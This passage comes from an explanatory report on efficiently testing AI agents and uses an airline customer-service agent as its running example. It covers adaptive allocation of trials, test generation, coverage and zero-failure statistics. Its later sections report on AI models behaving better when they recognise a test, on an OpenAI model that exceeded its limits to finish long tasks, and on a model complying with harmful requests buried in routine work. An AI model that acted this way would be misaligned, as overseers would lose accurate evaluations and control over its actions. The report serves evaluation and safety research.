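Reading the transcripts would also help catch broken tests, which get more trials, as broken agents do. Even a perfect agent will fail a scenario with a wrong answer key, so a method that looks for failures will keep choosing it. Maji and Chowdhury used τ-bench's 50 airline scenarios unmodified, although Rabanser and colleagues had excluded 24 of them because of errors. It isn't known how many of the recorded failures came from faulty scenarios.

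The agent also failed often, in about 42% of all trials by the same calculation as before, so a few trials were often enough to identify a weak scenario. An adaptive method learns much less from an agent that seldom fails. If the agent failed the airline's worst scenario 2% of the time, it would have an 82% chance of passing all of the first ten trials, and Thompson sampling would then shift trials to other scenarios, based almost entirely on their impact scores.

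Those scores are set by hand and don't change as results come in. They also depend on what the agent should do, not on what it might do wrong. A fare lookup scores 1 because the correct answer changes nothing in the database. But an agent that misunderstood the question might cancel the customer's booking, and that failure would still score 1. The airline could reduce this problem by scoring each scenario on the worst action the agent's tools allow, or by raising a score after an unexpectedly serious failure.

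The savings in money are less certain than those in trials. Maji and Chowdhury report that at 50 trials the contextual method found five times as many impact-weighted failures per dollar as uniform testing. But they count only the cost of the simulated customer, which was $0.067 for the contextual method and $0.098 for uniform testing, because they didn't have consistent records of what the agent cost. If the agent cost five cents a trial under both methods, the advantage would fall to about 3.5 times, the same as the advantage per trial.

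All the evidence comes from one agent in one industry. The significance tests compare different shuffles of the same 824 trials, so they show that the order of the results didn't create the advantage, but not that it would hold for another agent. The case for adapting to results at small budgets is still fairly strong, because even the crudest adaptive rule recovered more than twice as much as uniform testing. There is much weaker evidence for choosing the contextual method over the simple risk-aware rule.

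### Keeping some trials for low-ranked scenarios

A method that multiplies by impact can leave low-impact scenarios untested for a long time. An untested scenario with an impact of 1 has an average product of 0.5. For a scenario with an impact of 5, the average falls that low only after the agent passes eight times in a row. If the airline had 20 scenarios with an impact of 5 and the agent passed every trial, it would take about 160 trials to bring them all down to 0.5.

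Maji and Chowdhury warn that a scenario with few trials is unexamined rather than verified as safe, so the airline should publish the number of trials beside every pass rate.

A prompt that passes a few trials may still fail in later ones. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran 5,694 safety prompts five times each on a small language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, and 4,923 of them produced no unsafe answer. In a separate set of 150 runs per prompt, 790 of those 4,923 produced at least one. The overall rate of unsafe answers was 7.50% in the first set and 7.54% in the second, so five runs per prompt were enough to measure the average but missed about half of the prompts that could fail. Some of the 790 may be labelling errors, since the automated judge agreed with a human on only 80% of a sample of 200 answers and had 150 chances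 to make a mistake on each prompt.

They also tried to predict which of the clean prompts would fail later, using the wording of the prompts and the results of the first five runs on other prompts. The 10% of clean prompts with the highest predicted risk contained 25.4% of the hidden failures, or 2.54 times as many as a random 10%. Choosing the prompts most similar to ones that had already failed did almost as well, at 2.40 times. Both methods are useful for choosing which prompts to retest, but a tester who retested only the top 10% would have missed about three quarters of the hidden failures.

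Tax authorities have long faced a similar problem. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits the returns it considers most suspicious, but it also audits about 15,000 returns a year chosen at random within groups of taxpayers. The random audits reveal new kinds of misreporting and show how much tax goes unpaid overall. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) used IRS records from 2006 to 2014 to simulate different mixtures of the two kinds of audit, with 600 audits a year.

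| Method | Unpaid tax found | Average error in estimated misreporting |
|---|---|---|
| All audits aimed at the highest predicted amounts | $43.6 million | 16.4% |
| 10% random, the rest aimed | $41.3 million | 6.1% |
| All random | $12.7 million | 1.5% |

Making 10% of the audits random reduced the tax found by about 5%, a difference within the margin of uncertainty, and cut the error in the estimate by more than half. The targeted audits already had some variety by accident, because the model's predictions were imperfect and the returns changed from year to year. An airline that runs the same 50 scenarios repeatedly would get less of this variety, so it has more reason to set aside some trials for random selection.

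For example, suppose the airline ranks 10 of its 50 scenarios high and 40 low. It could reserve 400 of its 3,000 trials to run each low-ranked scenario ten times. It would then have a 97% chance of seeing a fault that appears in 30% of a scenario's trials, but only a 40% chance of seeing one that appears in 5%. The airline could use these trials to find scenarios it had badly misjudged and raise their scores, but it could not conclude that the rest were safe.

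*FailureScope* (2026) uses a similar minimum when it looks for weaknesses in language models. It sorts tasks into clusters, gives each cluster a minimum number of tests, and divides the rest according to cluster size. With 100 or more tests, dividing them equally among the clusters worked slightly better because it avoided neglecting the small ones.

### Measuring an average failure rate

The airline may also want to know how often its agent fails overall, perhaps to compare it with human staff. Averaging the results from Thompson sampling would overstate this rate, because the method concentrates trials on the scenarios that fail most. In the experiment above, the average would have been 87% for an agent that failed 42% of the time. Zhang and colleagues give a similar warning about CART's results.

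*Neyman allocation*, which Jerzy Neyman described in 1934, is designed for estimating an average. It gives each group of cases a number of trials proportional to N × S, where N is the size of the group and S is the standard deviation of its results. For a pass-or-fail result with failure probability p, S is √(p(1 − p)), which is largest when p is one half and zero when the agent always passes or always fails. A tester looking for failures would give the most trials to a scenario that always fails, but someone estimating an average needs very few trials of it because they all give the same result.

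The table below divides 1,000 trials among the three failures the airline scored earlier, using the same invented figures and assuming the airline already knows them.

| Failure | To estimate the average failure rate | To estimate the monthly loss | To find the costliest failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunding a non-refundable fare | 104 | 591 | 0 |
| Quoting the wrong baggage fee | 892 | 253 | 0 |
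| Paying a refund to a stranger | 4 | 156 | 1,000 |

The first two columns use Neyman allocation, but the second weights each failure by its cost in dollars, which multiplies S by that cost. The third column puts every trial where the expected cost per trial is highest. Refunds to strangers get 4, 156 or all 1,000 of the trials, depending only on what the airline wants to know. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) warns that aiming for a precise average can neglect small groups that matter for safety, and recommends a minimum number of trials for each group.

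In practice, the airline would have to estimate S from early trials, and the estimate can be far off. Suppose a group of conversations has a failure rate of 2%. There is a 90% chance that the first five trials will all pass, making the estimated standard deviation zero. A rule based only on this estimate would give the group no further trials. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, proposes a two-step version of Neyman allocation that has this weakness if the first step has few trials.

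Morikawa and colleagues simulated five groups with error rates from 2% to 35% and compared each method's mean squared error with that of an ideal allocation based on the true standard deviations. Dividing the trials equally gave an error 1.4 to 1.5 times the ideal. Choosing each trial from the latest estimates was much worse, with an error 5 to 79 times the ideal. Their own method applies Thompson sampling to the standard deviations. It draws a plausible standard deviation for each group, then runs the trial that would reduce uncertainty most if those values were correct. Its error was at most 1.14 times the ideal.

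*Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a different safeguard. The method first runs every task the same number of times, then uses the results from all the tasks together to estimate how variable each one is. Even a task that has always passed keeps some estimated variability, and every task gets at least one more run. Across six language models and 18 groups of benchmark tasks, this reduced the variance of the average score by 12.8% with a budget of eight runs per task and by 33.6% with 64. The larger reduction is about what 50% more runs would give.

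These gains grow with the budget, whereas Maji and Chowdhury's advantage was largest at the smallest budget. Estimating how variable each task is takes many runs, so a budget of eight runs per task leaves few to redistribute. Finding a scenario that fails most of the time takes only a handful. Getting the estimates from another source also reduces the number of runs spent on estimation. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) uses a stand-in model's uncertainty to decide where to test, and reports a mean squared error 16% below that of simple random sampling, compared with 9% below when the tests were divided equally among the same groups.

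The airline also has to choose between running more scenarios and running more trials of each. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) examines this choice for coding tasks. Suppose the airline draws its scenarios at random from a large pool and runs each one k times, with B trials in total. The variance of its estimated average is (kV + W)/B, where V is the variance of the failure rate between scenarios and W is the average variance between trials of the same scenario. This is smallest when k = 1. With 3,000 trials and invented values of V = 0.05 and W = 0.10, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points for 3,000 scenarios run once each and 3.2 points for 50 scenarios run 60 times each. Running each scenario once is therefore the best plan for measuring the average, although it would probably miss a rare fault in any one scenario.

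### Comparing agents and checking one scenario

Many evaluators want to know which of several agents is best, which can take fewer tasks than listing failures or measuring an exact average. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) tested the shortcut mentioned earlier of using only tasks with middling pass rates. Across eight benchmarks, the ranking of agents stayed stable even when the software around the models changed, but predictions of their scores became less accurate. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, 2026) studied how to choose tasks one at a time to rank agents and found that Elo, the chess rating system, was a consistently reliable way to rank them from limited data.

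The number of tasks needed varies widely. *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?* (2026) found that reaching the same decision between two agents as the full benchmark took 15% of the tasks for one benchmark, 25% for τ-bench and 90% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks. For a related set, SWE-bench Lite, even 95% of the tasks left too many comparisons undecided. In one example from *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), running 60 of 296 coding tasks gave an estimate of a model's success rate to within 0.8 percentage points and cut the cost from $114 to $20. An airline would need to run its full set of scenarios at least once to find out which of these cases they resemble.

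If the airline only needs to check that one scenario still meets a required pass rate, it can stop testing as soon as the evidence is strong enough. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes a test that distinguishes a 90% pass rate from an 80% one. The test takes about 109 trials if the number is fixed in advance. If the tester instead updates the evidence after each trial and stops when it crosses a set limit, the test takes about 52 trials on average for an agent that still passes 90% of the time. The airline could use the remaining trials on other scenarios.

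Maji and Chowdhury recommend separate budgets for finding failures and for estimating reliability. The 300 trials already set aside for randomly drawn customer conversations can also be used to estimate the average failure rate. If the agent failed 5% of them, the 95% margin of error would be about 2.5 percentage points. Reserving another 400 trials for low-ranked scenarios would leave 2,300 for Thompson sampling or the simpler risk-aware rule.

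## Writing new tests during evaluation, and what they do to coverage

Thompson sampling and Neyman allocation divide trials among existing scenarios. If the airline never wrote a scenario about a half-used return ticket, neither method will add one. A language model can write new scenarios in seconds, but the airline still has to work out which ones are missing, and that depends on how it measures coverage.

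### Three measures of coverage

An evaluator can count the hazards on a list, the combinations of conditions, or the kinds of real use that the tests have exercised.

Combinations are the hardest to cover. Fifty scenarios can exercise at most 0.17% of the airline's 28,800 combinations. Software testers often aim instead to cover every pair of values, such as each fare type with each payment method, because one or two particular conditions are enough to trigger many faults. The airline has only 523 such pairs, and each scenario exercises 15 of them, so 50 well-chosen scenarios could cover up to 92% of the pairs. They could still miss a fault that occurs only when three conditions are present at once.

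The table compares three invented suites of 50 scenarios. It assumes the airline has listed 20 hazards and sorted its past conversations by type of request.

| Suite | Listed hazards exercised | Pairs of conditions exercised | Share of real conversations whose kind appears in the suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the hazard list | 90% | 50% | 12% |
| Designed to cover pairs | 35% | 82% | 30% |
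| Copied from random customer records | 20% | 45% | 85% |

A safety reviewer who saw only the first column would approve of the first suite, even though about seven in eight customers ask for something it doesn't contain. The third suite covers what most customers ask for but misses 16 of the 20 hazards.

Each measure can also mislead when used alone. Share of real use gives almost no weight to rare requests. In the earlier illustration, refunds to strangers came up in 50 of 50,000 conversations, so dropping them from a suite would lower this measure by 0.1 percentage points, although they caused $1,500 of the $8,500 monthly loss. Hazard coverage depends on how many hazards are listed. If the airline has tested for 18 of 20 listed hazards and then discovers another, its coverage falls from 90% to 86%, even though it now knows about more hazards.

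The airline can estimate how much real use it has missed with a method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. It counts the kinds of request that appear exactly once in a random sample of conversations, then divides by the number of conversations in the sample. The result estimates the share of all conversations whose kind of request isn't in the sample. If 24 kinds appeared once each in the 300 random conversations the airline set aside earlier, that share would be about 8%.

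*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), a guide from Singapore's AI safety institute, recommends test cases that reflect the system's purpose, span its topics, failure modes and levels of difficulty, and imitate the ways people use it, including indirect and malicious questions. The guide advises mapping the categories first and then choosing cases from each. It sets no numerical target for coverage, so the airline would have to choose its own.

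### How a program writes new tests

Automated systems for writing tests differ in detail, but most follow some version of this loop:

1. A language model, the *generator*, proposes a scenario and a rule for judging it. For example, a customer who has flown the outbound half of a return ticket asks for a refund on the rest.
2. The agent runs the scenario, ideally several times.
3. A program or a second language model judges each run against the rule.
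4. The system looks for a weak region, meaning a group of similar scenarios that the agent often fails.
5. The generator writes more scenarios in that region, changing the fare, the reason or the wording.
6. The system removes near-copies, so that one fault doesn't fill the suite.
7. A person or a model checks that the scenario could happen in real use. Making this check before the agent runs the scenario saves trials.

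A system that writes tests during evaluation has to divide its effort between searching new areas and exploring a weak region it has already found. *ProbeLLM* treats this as a tree search in which each test can produce further tests. It gives a test the score f/n + β√(ln N/n), where n is the number of new tests produced from it, f is how many of those the model failed, N is the number produced from its parent, and β sets how much the search favours less-explored areas.

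Suppose β is 0.5 and the parent has two branches. The agent has failed 10 of its 20 tests about date changes and none of its 2 tests about seat upgrades. Date changes score 0.70 and seat upgrades score 0.62, so the program writes another test about date changes. If the agent passed the next three tests about date changes, that branch would score 0.62 and seat upgrades would score 0.63, so the program would switch to seat upgrades.

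The program uses the same formula to choose between a broad search and a local one. In the broad search, it groups past questions by meaning, shows the generator a typical question from each group, and asks for a new question on a different topic. In the local search, the generator changes names or details in an existing question. The generator can search the web and run code to work out the correct answer, and the method uses only questions whose answers it can verify. The airline could meet that condition by specifying the correct final state of the bookings database.

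Afterwards, the program sorts the failures into failure modes by what went wrong as well as by topic, because an agent might fail one refund question through bad arithmetic and another by misreading the policy. It also compares the failures at the edge of each group with the most similar tests that the model passed. If an agent failed on half-used tickets bought with air miles but passed when the customer had paid by card, the comparison would help a developer see which tickets the fault affects.

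*ProbeLLM* reports a search for failures in 12 models from 2024 and 2025, starting from questions in five benchmarks. For four of the models, the search found 10 to 19 groups of failures per model, while the existing benchmarks found 2 to 6. For Llama-3.1-8B, the search and the benchmarks each produced about 240 grouped failures, so the search didn't find more groups just by collecting more failures. Each test cost less than $0.10 to produce. But about a third to a half of the failures fitted no group, so a developer would still have many isolated cases to read.

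The paper also defines an ideal score that counts failures in each mode only up to a cap. With a cap of three, 44 failures in one mode would score 3, while two failures in each of 11 modes would score 22. This would correct the repeated-failure problem in Maji and Chowdhury's score, but it is hard to optimise directly. The search formula still rewards every failure equally, so the variety has to come from the broad search.

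Single questions can't show how an agent behaves over a long conversation. Petri, a tool from Anthropic, generates whole interactions. A tester writes a short *seed instruction* describing a situation or behaviour to explore. An *auditor* model then invents the details, plays the user, and simulates the results of the tested model's tool calls. A judge model scores the transcript. Anthropic turned to automated auditing because the range of possible behaviours had become too wide for researchers to test by hand.

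Choosing what to test still takes a lot of human work. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a library of 181 seeds, 70 of them new, and explains how its researchers write them. They brainstorm widely, drawing partly on real incidents, and discard ideas that are redundant or unclear about what they measure. They try the drafts on a few models, sometimes including older ones that misbehave more readily, which helps show whether a seed can provoke the behaviour at all. Then they read the transcripts and revise the seeds.

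### Predicting failures with a stand-in

A tester can also predict which situations will cause failures before running them. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to estimate the chance of failure from any starting situation. They trained it on the results of a *surrogate*, a similar agent whose past failures stand in for those of the agent under test.

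The program then draws situations at random from normal operation. With probability ε, it runs the first one it draws. Otherwise, it keeps drawing until the network predicts a chance of failure above a threshold, usually 50%, and runs that one. After every 5,000 tests, it retrains the network on the real agent's results, so the predictions gradually describe that agent instead of the surrogate.

Yang and colleagues ran up to 150,000 tests in each of three simulated environments, in which agents hunted prey, navigated to landmarks without colliding, or walked on two legs over rough ground. They measured *precision*, the share of predicted failures that were real, and *recall*, the share of failing situations that the network identified. The table shows both measures at the start and after 150,000 tests.

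| Environment | Random share (ε) | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 0% | 6% → 35% | 56% → 10% |
| Hunting | 20% | 6% → 25% | 56% → 24% |
| Navigation | 20% | 14% → 64% | 37% → 51% |
| Walking | 0% | 17% → 30% | 41% → 4% |
| Walking | 20% | 17% → 35% | 41% → 27% |

Precision rose in every case, so the program wasted fewer tests. But in two of the environments, the network recognised a smaller share of the failures than before. This drop was worst with no random tests, because the program trained on the situations it had chosen and then chose more like them. In the walking environment, the network ended up recognising only 4% of the situations that made the agent fall. A tester who watched only the failure rate would have thought the search was improving.

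Setting ε above zero guarantees that the program will eventually reach every kind of failure, but this can take a long time. If a failure occurs in 1 of 100,000 conversations and a fifth of the tests are random, the program will need an average of 500,000 tests for a random one to reach that failure.

The airline has only 3,000 trials, so it couldn't retrain a network this way. Yang and colleagues also tried a less demanding version that adjusts the weights given to three existing networks. After 10,000 tests, it predicted failures better than the retrained network in all three environments. However, one of the three networks had been trained on data from the agent under test, and an airline with a new agent would have nothing so well matched. Its nearest equivalent would be transcripts from the previous version, which could suggest where to start.

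### Turning incidents into tests

All of these methods search for failures in situations that a person or model thought to simulate, but real use produces others. OpenAI gave staff limited access to a model built to work alone for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026), the company paused access after it saw unwanted behaviour that its pre-deployment tests had missed.

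The model sometimes exceeded its limits to finish a task. Earlier models tended to stop when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. Some of its actions looked acceptable individually but formed an unacceptable sequence. A suite of short tasks could include every kind of request that staff made and still miss this behaviour, because it wouldn't cover long tasks. OpenAI concludes that evaluations should match the mix and length of tasks in real use.

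OpenAI wrote new adversarial tests based on the incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions over long tasks, added a monitor that reviews the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work, and gave users more control. Before restoring access, it recreated a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved and ran them with the new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. It reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks between restoring limited access and publishing its account.

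The case is good evidence that real use can reveal failures a fixed suite misses, but weaker evidence about how much the new tests helped. OpenAI says improving on them led to safer behaviour in production, but it gives no figures, and it also changed training, monitoring and user controls. It acknowledges that a recreated situation doesn't always lead to the same action, because the model's behaviour varies and the reconstruction is imperfect.

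An airline could use the same approach on a smaller scale. Suppose a clerk notices that the agent paid one customer six refunds on the same ticket, each just below the payment cap. A rule that checks single payments would pass all six, so the new test needs a rule that totals the payments across the conversation. The evaluator should recreate the situation and run the old version of the agent enough times to see whether it fails again. If it never does, the test may have left out whatever caused the incident. The evaluator can then write variations, with four refunds or two tickets, and withhold some of them from the developers to check whether the developers fixed the underlying fault or only the original example.

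Incidents have a bias of their own, because they become tests only if someone notices them. A customer who receives an undeserved refund is unlikely to complain. (An incident can also be a reason to start a new round of testing, a separate use that a later section covers.)

### Keeping results comparable

A suite that keeps growing makes it hard to tell whether the agent has changed. Suppose the agent fails 10% of trials on the airline's original 50 scenarios. The airline then adds 50 generated scenarios from weak regions, where the agent fails 40% of trials. With the same number of trials on each set, the overall failure rate rises from 10% to 25%, even though the agent hasn't changed.

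Anthropic similarly warns that the absolute values of Petri's scores depend on how many seeds could plausibly provoke each behaviour, a number it calls "largely arbitrary", so the scores are mainly useful for comparing models on the same seeds. Even that comparison can mislead when the search adapts to each model. In another account of automated auditing, Anthropic notes that failure rates may differ partly because the search missed the version of a situation most likely to make a particular model fail.

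The airline can solve most of this problem with a *fixed core*, a set of scenarios that it runs unchanged in every round and reports separately. Singapore AISI recommends preparing such regression sets before deployment for later monitoring. The airline could run each of 50 core scenarios ten times over the year, using 500 of the 2,300 trials left for adaptive testing. The rest of the suite could then change as often as needed.

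If a model plays the customer or judges the result, upgrading that model would change the test even if the scenarios stayed the same. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) compared Petri's judges with human labels on 65 transcripts. A judge that scored one quality at a time agreed with people better than the default judge, which scores them all together. Switching to the better judge would be sensible, but it could change the scores. After any such change, the airline could run both the old and new versions of the agent on the new test to compare them under the same conditions.

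A core also becomes less informative with use. Developers fix the failures it reveals, and after a few rounds a perfect score may show only that they know those 50 scenarios well. The airline should therefore replace a few scenarios at a time, using the same comparison of old and new versions, and consider the core's results alongside those from tests the developers haven't seen.

### Blind spots that models share

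A generator can't write a test for a problem it doesn't recognise. Suppose the generator and the agent both wrongly rule out all refunds after a short schedule change. The generator would write a test that treats refusal as the right answer, the agent would refuse, and the judge would record a pass if it made the same mistake. Thousands of such tests would increase the number of scenarios and pairs covered without revealing the mistake.

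Singapore AISI warns that a model used as a judge may have the same biases as the system it tests. In *ProbeLLM*'s main experiments, GPT-5.2 wrote the questions, judged the answers and described the errors. *ProbeLLM* reports that human reviewers confirmed that the questions were good and the judging was reliable, which makes wrong answer keys less of a concern. But reviewers who see only the generated questions can't identify the ones the generator missed.

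Using models from different developers helps somewhat. For *Petri 2.0*, Anthropic used auditor models from two companies and judge models from three. Models trained on much of the same public text may still share mistakes, so the airline needs some evidence that doesn't come from a model. It could have its refund staff write the answers for a sample of cases and check payments directly in the database. It could also compare the generated requests with those in the random customer conversations, which show what customers actually ask.

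### When a model recognises a test

An agent that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real customer. Monitoring the agent in real use may not make up for this, because pre-deployment tests by the UK's AI Security Institute indicate that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

A model's recognition that it is being tested matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence on this is recent and incomplete. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task that tempted them to take a forbidden shortcut, with and without a line stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while the previous version, Fable 5.1, took it in 57%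 and 53%. The effect on Fable 5.2 is large enough to take seriously, although the author calls the work very tentative and it covers only one artificial task.

Anthropic found similar evidence in its own checks. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company examined the internal activity of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated audits. It linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that the company doesn't say whether those choices made the model look safer, or by how much.

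Counting how often a model mentions being tested would miss most of the problem. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites UK tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore measure realism by showing the tested model one audit transcript and one from real use, and asking which is more realistic. If the model couldn't tell them apart, it would pick the audit half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked ordinary Petri audits 10% of the time, and GPT-5.5 picked them 1% of the time.

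To improve on this, they had the auditor draft several versions of each message. A copy of the tested model criticised each draft and then chose the version that looked most like real use. The win rate rose to 26% for Sonnet 4.6 and 6% for GPT-5.5, so most audits were still easy to recognise. The tests also drifted from their purpose, most of all with GPT-5.5, which took the test's aim into account in only 9% of its criticisms, compared with 49% for Claude Opus 4.8. *Petri 2.0* describes a related problem. Filtering out implausible messages and rewriting the seeds cut signs of test awareness in Claude models by a median of 47%, but some models then overlooked the opportunity to misbehave because it was less obvious, so a clean result may mean only that the model did not notice the opportunity.

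More realistic tests can also find different failures. Sonnet 4.6 refused many harmful requests when they were made bluntly in the ordinary audits, but went along with some when the auditor placed them inside routine work or built up to them gradually. GPT-5.5 showed less concerning behaviour in the realistic audits, which left out the dramatic situations that had led it to take drastic action. Ahlqvist and colleagues also tried using a similar amount of computing for longer audits with many branches. The worst branch of each audit showed more concerning behaviour than the realistic audits did, but it was easier to recognise as a test. An evaluator who thinks the model is hiding its behaviour has more reason to devote computing to realism than one who wants a long list of faults.

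The airline has an advantage over a general auditor because it owns the real system. In an experiment on audits for cheating at tasks, Anthropic gave the auditor instructions, tool definitions and code from real deployments, and the average win rate rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. Better wording alone does much less. *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism* found that the harmful scenarios and the unnatural structure of the conversations still gave the audits away. The airline could therefore test its agent with the live instructions, a copy of the bookings database, and conversations modelled on real ones from start to finish.

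It could also repeat peralice's experiment by running some scenarios with and without a line stating that they are tests. If the agent failed less often with the line, the airline would know that recognising a test changes the agent's behaviour, and that a good test result may overstate how well it treats customers. If the line made no difference, the airline still couldn't rule out such an effect, because the agent might have recognised the unlabelled tests too.

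## What adaptively chosen tests can establish

By the end of testing, the airline may have run some scenarios often and others hardly at all, added new ones, and stopped when the results seemed clear. Each of these choices affects what it can conclude. The results are easiest to interpret if the agent never failed a test, but even then they rule out less than they may seem to.

### What a clean record shows

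If an agent fails a share p of conversations, the chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The *95% upper bound* is the value of p at which that chance is 5%. An agent with a higher failure rate would pass all n trials less than 5% of the time. Solving for p gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to the earlier shortcut of 3/n when n is large. The last column of the table shows each bound applied to the airline's 50,000 conversations a month.

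| Clean trials | Highest failure rate they allow | Failures a month at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 19,700 |
| 17 | 16% | 8,100 |
| 29 | 10% | 4,900 |
| 299 | 1% | 500 |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | 50 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 5 |

The shortcut 3/n works well from about 30 trials upwards, but with 6 trials it gives 50% instead of 39%. The scenarios that never failed in Maji and Chowdhury's airline study had only 6 to 17 trials each, so the agent could still fail as often as 39% of the time in a scenario with 6 trials and 16% in one with 17. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating whole AI systems, uses the same formula and adds that the bound does not measure the actual failure rate. An agent that completes 299 trials without a failure might fail nearly 1% of conversations or none at all.

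If the airline ran all 3,000 trials in its budget and saw no failures, the agent could still fail about 50 customers a month. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials, which would cost $180 with the cheapest agent priced earlier and $108,000 with the most expensive.

Engineers have long used this calculation to show that mechanical and electrical systems are reliable. According to *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024), a simple version assumes that every run has the same chance of failing. An AI agent's chance of failing varies by scenario, but the airline can still meet the assumption by drawing each trial at random from real conversations, because every draw then has the same chance of producing a failure.

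Repeating a few scenarios many times doesn't have the same effect. Suppose the agent always fails one kind of conversation, which makes up 5% of real use. If the airline draws 50 scenarios at random, there is an 8% chance that none of them is of that kind, and running each one 60 times doesn't change that chance. The 3,000 trials would provide a lot of information about those 50 scenarios, but for finding kinds of conversation that the agent always fails, n is 50 and the bound is 5.8%.

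Published results can be hard to interpret for this reason. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines zero and near-zero results reported by AI developers. OpenAI ran a single task repeatedly. Anthropic counted tasks, with 30 attempts at each, and Google counted a challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 5 to 30 attempts. None of these counts can serve as n in the formula. A 0% reported without the number of trials is even less useful, because it could be 0 out of 10 or a rounded 2 out of 500.

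Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test with no failures should change someone's mind. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to either 1% or 0.5% of prompts. If it passes 520 prompts, the number in the public safety benchmark AdvBench, the odds in favour of the lower rate rise about 14-fold. The odds rise only 1.3-fold if the choice is between 0.1% and 0.05%, and they barely change if it is between 0.01% and 0.005%. One failure in 520 would still favour 0.5% over 1% by about 7 to 1, because a model with a 1% rate would fail about five times on average. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are large enough for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones.

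### Why hard cases distort an average

Any method that favours hard cases, such as Thompson sampling, will overstate the average failure rate. Suppose the airline has 1,000 past conversations, and the agent would fail 40% of the 100 hard ones and 2% of the 900 easy ones, or 5.8% overall. If the airline tests 50 hard and 50 easy conversations, it will see a failure rate of about 21%.

The airline can correct this by weighting each result by its group's share of all conversations divided by that group's share of the tests. Hard conversations make up 10% of the pool and 50% of the tests, so each hard result gets a weight of 0.2. Each easy result gets a weight of 1.8. The expected 20 hard failures and one easy failure then have a total weight of 5.8, and dividing by 100 tests gives the correct 5.8%.

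*Active testing* applies the same idea to individual cases. In Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, a program chooses cases one at a time and records the probability q with which it made each choice. If it plans to test M cases from a pool of N, the weight of the m-th case is

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1).

If the program is equally likely to choose any remaining case, the weight is 1. Suppose it is making the first of 100 choices from a pool of 1,000. A case gets a weight of 0.28 if the program was five times as likely to choose it as random selection would have been, and 4.6 if it was one-fifth as likely. Averaging the weighted results gives an estimate with no systematic error, however the program used earlier results to set the probabilities.

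The probabilities still affect the estimate's precision, which is highest when they are proportional to each case's expected loss. For a pass-or-fail test, the expected loss is the chance of failing. Nobody knows this in advance, so Kossen and colleagues predicted it with a second model. They needed about a quarter as many labelled images as random sampling on two simpler datasets, and about half as many on a harder one, CIFAR-100. Using the tested model's own uncertainty worked less well, and in one experiment was worse than random sampling, probably because the model was confident about some of its mistakes.

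In *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation active testing requires enough to make it practical for language models. Their predictor was a language model that was given a few labelled examples at the start, needed no retraining, and could be much smaller than the tested model. On text-classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review was positive, active testing typically reduced the error in the estimated loss by 25% to 50% compared with random sampling, and sometimes by up to 80%. The median reduction in the main experiment was 32%.

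The method failed in one case, when a large model chose the film reviews. It kept choosing reviews with wrong labels, because a correct answer to a mislabelled review looks like a serious mistake. Of the 45 reviews on which the tested model seemed to do worst, 75% had the wrong label. Removing the suspicious reviews solved the problem. The airline faces the same risk if its answer keys contain errors, which weighting doesn't correct.

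Berrada and colleagues also estimated how far off a single run of active testing might be by repeatedly resampling its weighted results. Their intervals should contain the true error 95% of the time, but did so 88% of the time. In most runs with at least 100 labels, the figure was about 94%.

Easily obtained guesses about every case in the pool can improve the estimate further. The airline might have a judge model grade all 1,000 transcripts and ask its clerks to check 100 of them. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) subtracts the part of each result that the guess already explains, in a way that cancels out over the whole pool, so biased guesses don't bias the estimate. If the errors of the original estimate and of the correction have a correlation of 0.7, the best correction cuts the variance by 49%. The method also gives confidence intervals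 that become accurate as the number of checked cases grows. The experiments covered numerical prediction and image classification, so they don't show how well the method works for agents.

All these methods need a program that selects cases at random and records each case's probability of selection. A person who picks conversations on a hunch can't say how likely each choice was. Weighting can't correct for cases that had no chance of selection, so Kossen and colleagues gave every case a minimum probability. Large weights are also a problem, because one failure with a weight of 4.6 counts as much as 16 failures with a weight of 0.28 each.

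### Stopping when the results look good

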